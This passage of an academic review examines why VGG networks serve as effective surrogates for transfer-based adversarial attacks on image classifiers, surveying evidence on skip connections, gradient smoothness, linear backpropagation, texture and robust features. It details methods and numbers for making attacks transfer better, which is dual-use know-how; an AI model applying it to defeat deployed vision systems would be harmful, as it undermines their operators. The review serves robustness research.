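The most direct approach is to remove the skip connections and see what changes. Benz and colleagues did this with ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 while studying whether techniques that stabilise training also lower LIGS, their measure of how steady a network's gradient is around an image. Removing the connections made almost no difference to LIGS in ResNet-20. In ResNet-56, it changed LIGS considerably early in training but only marginally by the end.

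This is only weak evidence about surrogates, because a network could have a very steady gradient that no other network shares. Benz and colleagues did not report how well adversarial images made on the shortcut-free ResNets transferred.

Their transfer experiments show that a good surrogate can have skip connections, since a ResNet-50 without batch normalization outperformed plain VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, attacks from VGG-16 and ResNet-18, a more closely matched pair, transferred about equally well under I-FGSM once neither network had batch normalization. The rates were also close with momentum added, at 97.2% for VGG-16 and 96.6% for ResNet-18 against a DenseNet, and 44.1% and 45.1% against AlexNet. A large advantage from lacking skip connections should have appeared at least against AlexNet, where the rates are far from 100%. But the two networks also differ in their final layers and filter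 counts, which could have hidden an effect.

The Inception networks allow another rough comparison. In Petrov and Hospedales's tests with FGSM and C&W, Inception-ResNet-v2, which adds skip connections to Inception-style blocks, was a better surrogate than Inception-v3, which has none. Inception-ResNet-v2 is also much deeper, so skip connections may not be why it did better, but the result doesn't suggest that they make a surrogate much worse.

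Skip connections could also make a target easier to fool. Ravikumar and colleagues explain why ResNets are easy targets by citing earlier work that attributes this to skip connections and uses them to build stronger attacks. That work appears to be the Skip Gradient Method, which exploits skip connections in the surrogate and doesn't test whether they make a target weaker. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, Inception-ResNet-v2 was slightly harder to fool than Inception-v4, a similar network without skip connections. PGD images from ResNet-152 fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 19.1% of the time and Inception-v4 21.0% of the time. For images from DenseNet-201, the rates were 25.9% and 31.8%. Even if skip connections did weaken a target, that wouldn't explain why VGG beats another surrogate on the same target.

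None of these studies compares transfer from two surrogates that differ only in their skip connections. He and colleagues trained suitable pairs in 2015, with 18 and 34 layers. The 18-layer pair would be the better choice, because at 34 layers the plain network is clearly less accurate than the ResNet, and accuracy may affect transfer. The reverse experiment would add skip connections to a VGG wherever a layer's input and output have the same shape, retrain it, and attack the same targets from both versions.

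## Whether more linear gradients explain it

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a network's loss changes evenly around an image, the gradient at that image also holds for nearby images. That gradient is also more likely to reflect what the network has learned about the task than an accident of its weights. The argument for VGG is that its loss changes more evenly than a ResNet's or a DenseNet's, so its gradient points in a direction that other networks share.

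There is good evidence that surrogates with steadier gradients tend to transfer better, but very little on whether plain VGG is such a surrogate.

### Estimating transfer from two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, estimate the effect of a transfer attack by treating the target's loss as linear near the image. Write g_S for the surrogate's input gradient and g_T for the target's. A perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ · g_T, and an FGSM attacker sets δ to ε times the sign of g_S, so

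> rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ( sign(g_S) · g_T )

The rise is greatest when the two networks are the same. It depends on whether the two gradients agree in sign at each pixel, especially where the target is most sensitive, and not on the length of the surrogate's gradient.

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the estimate becomes ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Then cos θ is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that the attacker keeps when using a surrogate.

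Suppose an image has three pixels and the target's gradient is (3, −2, 1). One surrogate is smooth. The other has learned the same thing, but its gradient also contains noise, which for this image is (0, 3, −2).

| Surrogate | Gradient | Signs | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | (2, −1, 1) | (+, −, +) | (3 + 2 + 1)ε = 6ε |
| Noisy | (2, 2, −1) | (+, +, −) | (3 − 2 − 1)ε = 0 |

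The noise flips two of the three signs, and the attack does nothing to the target. The attacker wouldn't notice this from the surrogate, because attacking the noisy network raises its own loss by 5ε, while attacking the smooth one raises its loss by only 4ε. If a neighbouring image has the opposite noise, the gradient there is (2, −4, 3). Averaging the two noisy gradients gives (2, −1, 1), which restores the full effect.

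Like FGSM, the estimate is reliable only near the original image, though Demontis and colleagues note that it may hold for larger perturbations if the target's loss has little curvature.

### How transfer can run one way

The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain one-way transfer, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues point out.

The size of the target's gradient depends on the direction of transfer. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) uses this to explain one-way transfer between two networks of the same architecture. If one network's gradient is three times as long as the other's, the Euclidean estimate predicts three times the rise in loss when that network is the target. But this can't explain why VGG works better than another surrogate against the same target, since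 the target's gradient is the same for both.

Noise is another possible explanation, and it could apply to VGG. Suppose that, in the three-pixel example, the network with gradient (3, −2, 1) is the surrogate and the noisy network is the target. The attack changes the pixels in the directions (+, −, +). At the original image, this slightly lowers the noisy network's loss, at a rate of 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. Where the noise has reversed, the rate is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the two cases are equally common along the attack's path, the average rate is 4 and the attack works, even though the attack with surrogate and target swapped had no effect. The cosine between the two gradients at the original image is 0.09 for both attacks.

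Noise in the surrogate's gradients is built into the perturbation, while noise in the target's gradients can cancel out as the image moves. Attacks made on a smooth model could therefore fool a noisy model much more easily than the reverse. This would fit the one-way transfer that Su and colleagues found from VGG-16 to Inception-v2, if VGG-16 is the smoother of the two.

### Shattered gradients

Even in a well-trained network, the input gradient can vary from point to point almost like random noise, a phenomenon known as shattered gradients. Wu, Zhu and colleagues suspected that accurate networks share the broad shape of the loss but not these local fluctuations. To remove the fluctuations, they averaged the gradient over m noisy copies of the image:

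> G(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(x + ξᵢ, y)

Each ξᵢ is Gaussian noise, usually with a standard deviation of 15 levels. If the fluctuations at the copies were independent, averaging over 20 copies would reduce the fluctuations to 1/√20, or about 22%, of their original size.

Averaging more copies brought the surrogate's gradient closer to the target's. This held on average over 5,000 images, both for VGG-13-BN against VGG-16-BN and for DenseNet-121 against VGG-13-BN. A further test on one photograph split ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and the part perpendicular to it. A small change in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small change along the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the perpendicular part did not.

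They then compared ordinary I-FGSM with the averaged version at a budget of 15, allowing both 100 gradient computations per image. The ordinary attack took 100 steps of size 1, and the averaged attack took five steps of size 5 with 20 copies each. These are the transfer rates to DenseNet-121:

| Surrogate | Ordinary gradient | Averaged gradient | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 51.5% | 76.4% | 24.9 |
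| ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 81.3% | 28.8 |
| VGG-13-BN | 24.1% | 49.2% | 25.1 |
| VGG-19-BN | 27.1% | 57.5% | 30.4 |

The larger steps don't explain the improvement. In the earlier comparison by the same researchers, five ordinary steps of size 5 from VGG-13-BN did even worse than the 100 small steps here.

The batch-normalized VGGs gained about as much as the ResNets, so their gradients can't have been smooth to begin with. VGG's plain chain of convolutions evidently isn't enough to make them smooth.

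Extra noise doesn't seem to explain why VGG-BN is a poor surrogate either. If it did, averaging over 20 copies should have helped VGG-13-BN more than ResNet-34, but it roughly tripled the odds of success for both, and the gap between them stayed at 27 points. Averaging may leave some noise behind, but most of VGG-BN's disadvantage probably comes from something else.

Momentum, another way of steadying the gradient, gives similar results. Five-step attacks from VGG-13-BN to DenseNet-121 succeeded 28.4% of the time with momentum, 44.7% with noisy copies and 60.9% with both. The corresponding rates from ResNet-18 were 65.6%, 73.1% and 86.5%.

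Averaging made little difference to LeNet, a small early convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10, LeNet's FGSM transfer rate to ResNet-20 went from 29.0% to 28.7% with averaging, while ResNet-20's rate to a DenseNet rose from 71.6% to 90.0%. LeNet's gradient may already have been fairly smooth, in which case smoothness wasn't enough to make LeNet a good surrogate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues attribute LeNet's poor transfer to its low accuracy of 76.9%.

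### Taking out the ReLUs

Much of the unevenness in a network's gradient comes from its ReLUs. A ReLU has a derivative of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. If the input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the output barely changes, but the derivative jumps from 0 to 1, and the gradient that reaches the pixels changes with it.

Before trying to ignore ReLUs in the backward pass, Guo and colleagues tested removing them from the network. They started with their batch-normalized VGG-19, which labels 93.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and removed every ReLU from its last two blocks. This lowered the network's accuracy, so they also retrained it for various lengths of time. The table gives success rates in percent at a budget of about 8, against the original VGG-19 and a DenseNet.

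| Source of the gradient | FGSM, VGG-19 | FGSM, DenseNet | I-FGSM, VGG-19 | I-FGSM, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 66.7 | 39.9 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| ReLUs removed, not retrained | 45.0 | 27.4 | 90.9 | 75.0 |
| ReLUs removed, best retraining | 82.3 | 55.5 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| Linear backpropagation | 92.5 | 55.8 | 100.0 | 89.9 |

With I-FGSM, the damaged network was a better surrogate than the original even before retraining. With FGSM it was worse, so a more linear network is not always a better surrogate if it loses accuracy. The third row is an upper limit because Guo and colleagues chose the amount of retraining that transferred best, and both less and more retraining gave lower rates. A network they trained from scratch without these ReLUs also transferred better than the original.

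Linear backpropagation, or LinBP, is their name for ignoring the ReLUs only in the backward pass, which avoids the loss of accuracy. For a three-layer network with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, the two gradients are

> ordinary: W₁ M₁ W₂ M₂ W₃
>
> LinBP: W₁ M₁ W₂ W₃

where M₁ and M₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. Without M₂, the later layers contribute the fixed product W₂W₃, which no longer depends on the image.

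LinBP also raised FGSM's success rate against VGG-19 itself from 66.7% to 92.5%. For a single step of 8 levels, LinBP's simplified gradient therefore gave a better attack direction than the true gradient.

On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues applied LinBP to the last eight blocks of a ResNet-50. Ignoring the ReLUs during backpropagation enlarges the gradient through the residual branches, which would reduce the skip connections' share, so they scaled the branch gradient back to its ordinary size. At a perturbation budget of about 13, LinBP raised the average transfer rate of I-FGSM to five other networks from 38.6% to 75.5%. The Skip Gradient Method alone reached 52.1%, and the two methods together reached 78.9%.

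LinBP greatly improved both VGG-19 and ResNet-50 as surrogates, so neither had an especially linear gradient. The experiments can't show which was more linear, because the VGG classified CIFAR-10 images and the ResNet classified ImageNet images. They also didn't test a plain VGG, since the VGG-19 had batch normalization.

### Smoothness without similarity

A network's gradient can be smooth without being similar to other networks' gradients. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured smoothness and similarity separately. For smoothness, they used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in its most curved direction, and a lower average across images means a smoother network. For similarity, they used the cosine between the surrogate's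 gradient and the target's.

They also prove a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises with the surrogate's smoothness, the similarity of the gradients and the attack's success on the surrogate, and falls as either network makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Because it relies on worst-case values over all images, it shows the direction of each effect better than its size.

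The researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 in different ways. Some were trained with data augmentation, which alters the training examples. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, and Cutout blanks out a region. The researchers also treated label smoothing, which moves some of the label's probability to the wrong classes, as a kind of augmentation.

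Other surrogates were trained with regularization, which does not change the training data. Two of these methods penalise large derivatives with respect to the pixels. One penalises the derivatives of the loss (the input gradient), and the other penalises those of the class scores (the Jacobian). A third, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), trains the network toward weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

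The table gives results for a VGG-16 target trained in the ordinary way. The transfer rates are for untargeted PGD at a budget of 8. Where an entry has two rates, they are for the weakest and strongest augmentation.

| Surrogate's training | Gradient cosine with VGG-16 | Transfer rate to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 71.9%, 53.1% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8%, 46.8% |
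| CutMix | 0.036 | 37.6%, 15.7% |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 49.1%, 27.6% |
| Input gradient penalty | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 94.1% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 96.6% |

The input gradient penalty is the most useful case for testing linearity because it made the surrogate much smoother while barely changing its cosine similarity with the target. The transfer rate rose by 22 points.

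Label smoothing is the counterexample, because it also made the surrogate smoother but the cosine fell by two thirds and transfer got much worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that augmentation makes the surrogate learn from a different distribution of examples than the target did, so the two models' gradients diverge. Changing the labels seems to do more harm than changing only the images.

The smoothest surrogate also doesn't always produce the most transferable attacks. SAM produced less smooth networks than the input gradient penalty, but attacks made on them transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted tests on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty did better in 11 of 12.

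How much smoothness and similarity matter also depends on the perturbation budget. With DenseNet-121 as the CIFAR-10 target, the correlation between similarity and transfer fell from 0.88 at a budget of 4 to 0.59 at 16, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70. This makes sense because a larger perturbation takes the image further from the point where the attacker first computed the gradient. On ImageNette, however, similarity remained the stronger predictor at every budget. Across both datasets, the two together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer rates.

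These correlations come from training the same kind of network in different ways. They suggest which properties would make VGG a good surrogate, but the experiments use VGG-16 only as a target, so they don't show that VGG has those properties.

### Measurements on plain VGG

Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of plain VGG-16 with those of other ImageNet networks by averaging the cosines between them over 100 photographs. The table lists these averages with the transfer rates for FGSM with changes of about 23 levels. When the target is a ResNet, the ResNet columns cover the other two ResNets.

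| Target | Cosine with VGG-16 | Cosine with ResNets | Transfer from VGG-16 | Transfer from ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 77% | 71%, 75% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.02 | 0.03, 0.04 | 80% | 72%, 73% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.02 | 0.03, 0.04 | 75% | 66%, 71% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 0.01 | 92% | 77%, 84%, 85% |

All the cosines are tiny, and Liu and colleagues describe the gradients as nearly orthogonal. They take this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for ImageNet networks. But 0.02 is several times larger than the cosine between two random directions in 150,528 dimensions, which is typically about 0.003 in magnitude. This comparison is only rough because neighbouring pixels are related.

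The Euclidean estimate implies that an attacker with a cosine of 0.02 would need a perturbation 50 times as large as in a direct attack. In practice the increase was smaller. Liu and colleagues could fool VGG-16 directly with an average change of about 1.6 levels, but those images rarely fooled other networks. Most images did when the change was about 23 levels, or 15 times as large. The linear estimate therefore explains why transfer needs much larger perturbations, but it doesn't accurately predict the size of the increase.

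On GoogLeNet, VGG-16 has both the higher cosine and the higher transfer rate, as the linearity explanation predicts. But the cosines, 0.02 and 0.01, are rounded to two decimals, so the real difference between them could be very small.

For the ResNet targets, however, VGG-16's gradient was less similar to the target's than another ResNet's was, yet its images fooled the targets more often in all six comparisons, by 2 to 9 points. Each gap is only a few images out of 100, but gradient similarity at the original image clearly doesn't account for VGG's performance here. The targets' loss may keep rising for longer along VGG's gradient, as expected if that gradient followed the broad shape of the loss rather than its local fluctuations. Or the cosine may depend heavily on a few pixels with large gradients, whereas FGSM gives every pixel equal weight.

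Liu and colleagues report one observation that is evidence against VGG having an unusually even loss. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish within a plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and mapped the labels that five networks gave to the altered images. Only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong labels inside the region it classified correctly. A network with a very even loss shouldn't have a hole like this, though the ​observation comes from a single photograph. They suggest that such holes may explain why some small perturbations fool a network without transferring.

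ReLU counts are also inconclusive about whether VGG is more linear. A signal passes through 15 ReLUs in VGG-16 and up to 49 in ResNet-50, which suggests that VGG is more linear. But VGG-16's early layers are so large that it has about 13.6 million ReLU units in total, compared with about 9.6 million in ResNet-50, and each unit can switch on or off as the image changes.

Plain VGG probably has a smoother gradient than an ordinary ResNet. The best evidence is that Benz and colleagues found a higher LIGS in ResNets without batch normalization, and their FGSM results suggest the same for VGG-16. If plain VGG's gradient is smoother, linearity would be part of how the lack of batch normalization helps, not a separate advantage of VGG's design. This explanation would also fit the finding that a ResNet-50 without batch normalization is a better surrogate than plain VGG-19.

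But none of these studies tests the key premise, that plain VGG has the more linear loss, by measuring its smoothness alongside that of a ResNet and a DenseNet. Liu and colleagues' cosines don't include a DenseNet. A direct test would compute LIGS or the Hessian's largest eigenvalue for plain VGG-16, VGG-16-BN, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on the same photographs. Another test would average each model's gradient over noisy copies of a photograph, which should improve attacks from plain VGG the least if its gradient is already the smoothest.

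## Whether VGG's features explain it

VGG may also make a good surrogate because of what it has learned to detect in images. People often conflate three versions of this idea: that VGG relies heavily on texture, that it relies on robust features, and that it learns generic features that later networks also learn.

Researchers disagree about how texture relates to robustness. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, list texture among the sources of non-robust features, which small perturbations can reverse. Benz and colleagues suspect that an image's style is robust, because changing it normally means changing the pixels a lot. Evidence that VGG relies on texture therefore doesn't settle whether its features are robust.

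### Texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that each combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks sorted them into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the networks mostly chose the texture.

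| Network | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| AlexNet | 57.1% | 42.9% |

The VGG-16 here is the plain Oxford version, but its first place may be partly an artefact of how Geirhos and colleagues made the images. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Their method normally works by matching the internal responses of a VGG-19, so the textures may have been especially easy for a VGG to recognise. When they instead cut object outlines out of texture photographs as a control, the networks showed less bias towards texture.

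Texture reliance doesn't predict transfer well across these four networks. VGG-16 was a better surrogate than AlexNet in Su and colleagues' comparison, which fits the texture claim. But VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ by only five points in texture share, and AlexNet, which relies on texture least, made the best universal perturbations in the sea lion experiment.

Texture could still help explain why attacks transfer at all. Geirhos and colleagues cite a modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five predictions include the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. Local patterns are evidently enough to identify many ImageNet objects, so most networks trained on ImageNet probably learn them. That gives VGG no advantage over other surrogates that have learned them.

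A more direct test would use a surrogate that has learned to ignore texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with every photograph redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. When an image's shape and texture indicated different classes, the network chose the shape in 81% of cases, up from 22%. They trained an AlexNet and a VGG-16 in the same way, but they tested robustness only against distortions such as noise and blur, not adversarial attacks.

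If attacks from the stylized ResNet-50 transferred worse, the model's lower accuracy could be the reason. It labels 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on both stylized images and ordinary photographs reaches 74.6% and would make a fairer comparison. Even then, changing the training images can itself reduce transfer, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues found with CutMix and Mixup.

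### What makes a feature robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. They scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is ρ-useful for some ρ > 0 if it agrees with the label on average:

> E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

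It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees after the worst perturbation δ that the rules allow:

> E[ inf over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.5. If the attacker can lower it by at most 0.2 on any image, the average stays at 0.3 or above, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8 on every image, the average falls to −0.3, and the feature points to the wrong class on average.

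Ordinary training favors useful features, whether or not they are robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data therefore learn many of the same non-robust features, and that a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will also fool the others.

### How well VGG learns from a ResNet's perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to show that non-robust features carry real information, so they built a training set whose labels all look wrong. They perturbed each image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the image to match. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

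In one version, the wrong label was always the next class in the list. The visible content of each image then conflicted with its new label, so the network could learn anything useful for the test only from the perturbations. The network still labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images perturbed with a ResNet-50. The more an architecture learned from these images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. VGG-16 learned the least and was the hardest to fool. The same relationship appeared in targeted attacks.

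VGG-16 was the target in this experiment, so the result provides little direct evidence about VGG as a surrogate. If anything, it suggests that VGG is a poor one, because if VGG-16 shares few non-robust features with ResNet-50, attacks crafted on VGG-16 should also transfer poorly to ResNet-50.

VGG could still be a good surrogate if it had learned a small set of non-robust features that other networks also use. An attack crafted on VGG would then change only features that ResNet-50 uses, while an attack crafted on ResNet-50 would also change some that VGG doesn't use. This could produce the one-way transfer that Su and colleagues observed. But ResNet-50 would also have features that the attack from VGG doesn't change, and it might still classify the image correctly using those.

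The lack of batch normalization may be limiting VGG here. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a similar set with randomly chosen wrong labels. The network never did better than guessing without batch normalization, but began to learn after about 25 passes through the data when batch normalization was included. If Ilyas and colleagues used plain VGG-16, its poor result could have the same cause.

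Not all adversarial perturbations contain features that another network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, who made perturbations that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn to classify well from them. Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared VGG-19's class scores for a perturbation alone with its scores for the perturbed photograph. The scores were strongly correlated for a universal perturbation, so the perturbation acted as a feature by itself. The correlation was weak for a perturbation made for a single photograph, and they conclude that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its image.

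### Whether robust features transfer better

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features, but Benz and colleagues argue that robust features transfer better. They note that adversarial images made on networks trained to resist attacks transfer well. They also point to the order in which networks learn features. They trained a ResNet-18 on images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features indicated another. With batch normalization, the network at first followed the robust features about 80% of the time, then came to rely mostly on the non-robust ones. Without it, the network followed the robust features throughout. Benz and colleagues also found that attacks made on a ResNet-18 transferred best when they stopped the network's training early.

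The perturbation budget makes the two views easier to reconcile. Ilyas and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of their perturbations to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on a subset of ImageNet. Under either limit, a perturbation spread evenly over the pixels changes each by about two levels out of 255. A feature that survives a change of two levels may not survive one of 16, so an attack with the usual budget could transfer by reversing features that count as robust at smaller budgets. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) goes further, arguing that robust and non-robust features are entangled, and uses the connection to make targeted attacks that transfer well.

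Benz and colleagues' account would explain VGG's success if VGG relied on robust features more than other networks do. Their direct attacks on the networks don't clearly support this. Under attack, plain VGG-16 was less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 when they limited the Euclidean length of the change, but slightly more accurate when each pixel could change by one level (1.8% against 0.5%).

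### The argument from style transfer

Style transfer adjusts a picture until a trained classifier's responses to it match the content of one image and the style of another. It works well with VGG but poorly with most other networks without special techniques. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) linked this difference to VGG-16's poor result in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. If VGG captures fewer non-robust features, matching its responses should change the picture in ways that make sense to people.

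Nakano tested the idea by replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist attacks. The style-transfer pictures were much better and, at first glance, looked about as good as VGG-19's, though they had more artefacts. But Nakano concluded that VGG "remains a mystery". Earlier studies had found VGG only slightly more robust than ResNets, and AlexNet more robust than VGG, even though AlexNet had a poor reputation for style transfer.

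In their reply, published with the comment, Ilyas and colleagues reported that AlexNet does work if the user takes the style from its early layers. They suggested that what matters is the robustness of these layers, not of the network's final answer. For a layer f, they measured

> R(f) = E[ max over x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖ ] / E[ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ]

Here x₁ and x₂ are two random images, and x′ is a slightly perturbed copy of x₁. The ratio compares the largest change that a small perturbation can cause with the usual difference between two images, so a low value means a robust layer. The first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the attack-resistant ResNet-50. VGG's later layers were not robust, and style transfer failed when it used only those layers.

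Robust early layers don't guarantee that ordinary transfer attacks will rely on robust features, because the input gradient also passes through the later layers. VGG's success at style transfer also may not come from learned features. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) reports that VGG beats ResNet even when both have random weights. The paper attributes ResNet's disadvantage to its skip connections, which produce low-entropy feature maps dominated by a few strong responses.

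### Attacking VGG's internal layers

Naseer and colleagues come closest to testing whether VGG's features help its attacks transfer. Their attack ignores the label and pushes the surrogate's internal response as far as possible from its original value:

> maximise over x′:  d( Fₙ(x), Fₙ(x′) ),  with every pixel within ε

Fₙ is the output of layer n, and d measures the distance between two outputs. The attack starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the two outputs would otherwise be identical and the gradient would be zero. In VGG, the third convolution of the third block worked best. The proposed explanation is that earlier layers detect patterns that are too simple, while later ones are too closely tied to the labels.

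Naseer and colleagues tried several layers in VGG, AlexNet and the small network SqueezeNet, and kept the best result for each network. Images made on VGG fooled Inception-v3 most often. In another test, images made on VGG-16 fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 more often than those made on ResNet-50, but ResNet-50's images worked better after it was trained to resist attacks. The researchers take this as support for the hypothesis that VGG's early layers are naturally robust.

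AlexNet is evidence against that explanation because its early layers, like VGG's, are almost as robust as those of the attack-resistant ResNet-50, yet it was a worse surrogate than VGG. Comparing VGG with ResNet-50 also can't isolate the effect of robust features, since the two networks differ in architecture as well.

In the same study, VGG-16 also did well as a surrogate for attacks that use only the network's final output. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three targets under attack at a budget of 16. Each cell lists accuracy on images made with ResNet-152, then with VGG-16. Lower accuracy means a better surrogate.

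| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.1 / 32.6 | 62.6 / 38.4 | 65.0 / 44.5 |
| I-FGSM | 80.9 / 69.2 | 85.3 / 75.2 | 93.1 / 85.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.9 / 20.4 | 44.8 / 19.7 | 47.7 / 26.8 |
| Diverse inputs | 15.9 / 14.7 | 17.3 / 16.6 | 20.0 / 21.5 |

VGG-16 was clearly the better surrogate for the first three attacks, so its advantage doesn't depend on attacking an internal layer. The internal-layer attack from VGG-16 was stronger still. It lowered the targets' accuracy to 5.3%, 5.9% and 14.1%, compared with between 95.3% and 100% on unaltered images.

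VGG-16's lead nearly disappeared when the attack used diverse inputs (random resizing and padding). Nakano suggests that such transformations weaken non-robust features. If so, they should help a ResNet more than a VGG that already relies on robust features. Benz and colleagues' results against Inception-v3 seem to fit this explanation, since diverse inputs raised the transfer rate by 26 points for the ordinary ResNet-50 and by 5 for plain VGG-19.

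The results for their other two surrogates don't fit this explanation, however. According to Benz and colleagues, removing batch normalization makes a network rely more on robust features, so diverse inputs should have helped networks without it less. But the ResNet-50 without batch normalization gained 18 points, while the VGG-19 with it gained only 9. The gain depended more on the architecture than on batch normalization, which suggests that robust features aren't the main reason for the difference.

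### Generic features

Shaar and colleagues attribute VGG-16's strong results under LTA, their image-generator attack, to "simpler, more generic feature representations". If VGG detects patterns that most networks use, disrupting those patterns should work against many targets. This resembles Su and colleagues' idea of VGG as the stem of later networks, but it concerns learned features rather than architecture.

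The size of LTA's perturbations makes it hard to draw conclusions about features. For images made on ResNet-50, Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, or a typical change of about 20 levels. An attack that kept every pixel within LTA's nominal budget of 16 levels could not go below about 24 decibels, so LTA must often have exceeded that budget. If its perturbations were larger on VGG-16 than on the ResNets, their size could explain VGG's lead.

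If VGG's features are generic, attacks on internal layers should work especially well from it. In Shaar and colleagues' comparison, three of the four attacks of this kind worked better from VGG-16 than from ResNet-50 against Inception-v3, but all four worked worse against the transformer ViT-B/16. VGG's features may be common among convolutional networks, but these results give little reason to think that all image classifiers share them.

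Comparing the networks' internal responses would test the claim more directly. One common method, centered kernel alignment, measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. If VGG's features are generic, its layers should match those of many architectures better than ResNet's layers do. The comparison should include perturbed images, because two networks can respond alike to ordinary photographs and differently to adversarial ones.

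### Experiments that would separate the claims

Only the claim about robust features has come close to being tested on transfer itself. Benz et al. and Naseer et al. both found that training a ResNet-50 to resist attacks made it a better surrogate. Robust features are a plausible reason, but this result doesn't show that an ordinarily trained VGG has them.

Testing attacks from a VGG-16 trained on stylized images could help distinguish the texture claim from the robust-feature claim. Under the texture claim, these attacks should transfer worse than those from an ordinary VGG-16. Under the robust-feature claim, they should transfer better if ignoring texture makes a network rely on more robust features. Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained on stylized images handled most distortions better than an ordinary ResNet-50, but resistance to distortions doesn't guarantee resistance to adversarial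 attacks.

If VGG relies on features that survive a change of one or two levels but not 16, its advantage over other surrogates should grow with the perturbation budget. The generic-feature claim gives no particular reason to expect this.

Researchers could also repeat the wrong-label experiment with perturbations made on VGG-16. Other architectures should learn well from these images if VGG's non-robust features are generic, and learn little if VGG relies mainly on robust features. Ilyas and colleagues made such a training set with an attack-resistant network. A new network trained on it labelled 5.8% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 43.7% when the perturbations came from an ordinary network.

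## Depth, accuracy and training as rival explanations

VGG-16 has different kinds of layers from its competitors, but it is also shallow and inaccurate by later standards, and most researchers generate their attacks with a copy that somebody else trained years ago. Its depth, accuracy or training could each explain its record as a surrogate.

### Depth and size

Wu, Zhu and colleagues looked for a general rule by using many ImageNet networks as surrogates to attack a batch-normalized VGG-19. They plotted each surrogate by its error rate on ordinary photographs and its number of parameters. The best surrogates had low error rates and few parameters, while those with many errors or many parameters did much worse. The researchers left out VGG surrogates because these would have been attacking a model from their own family, so the plot provides no direct evidence about VGG networks as surrogates.

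If smaller, more accurate models make better surrogates, VGG-16 should be a poor one. It makes more errors than the ResNets and DenseNets in Su and colleagues' comparison, and its 138 million parameters are more than twice as many as ResNet-152's. But three quarters of those parameters are in one fully connected layer. VGG-16 is small if size is measured by the number of layers, and the rule might then favour it.

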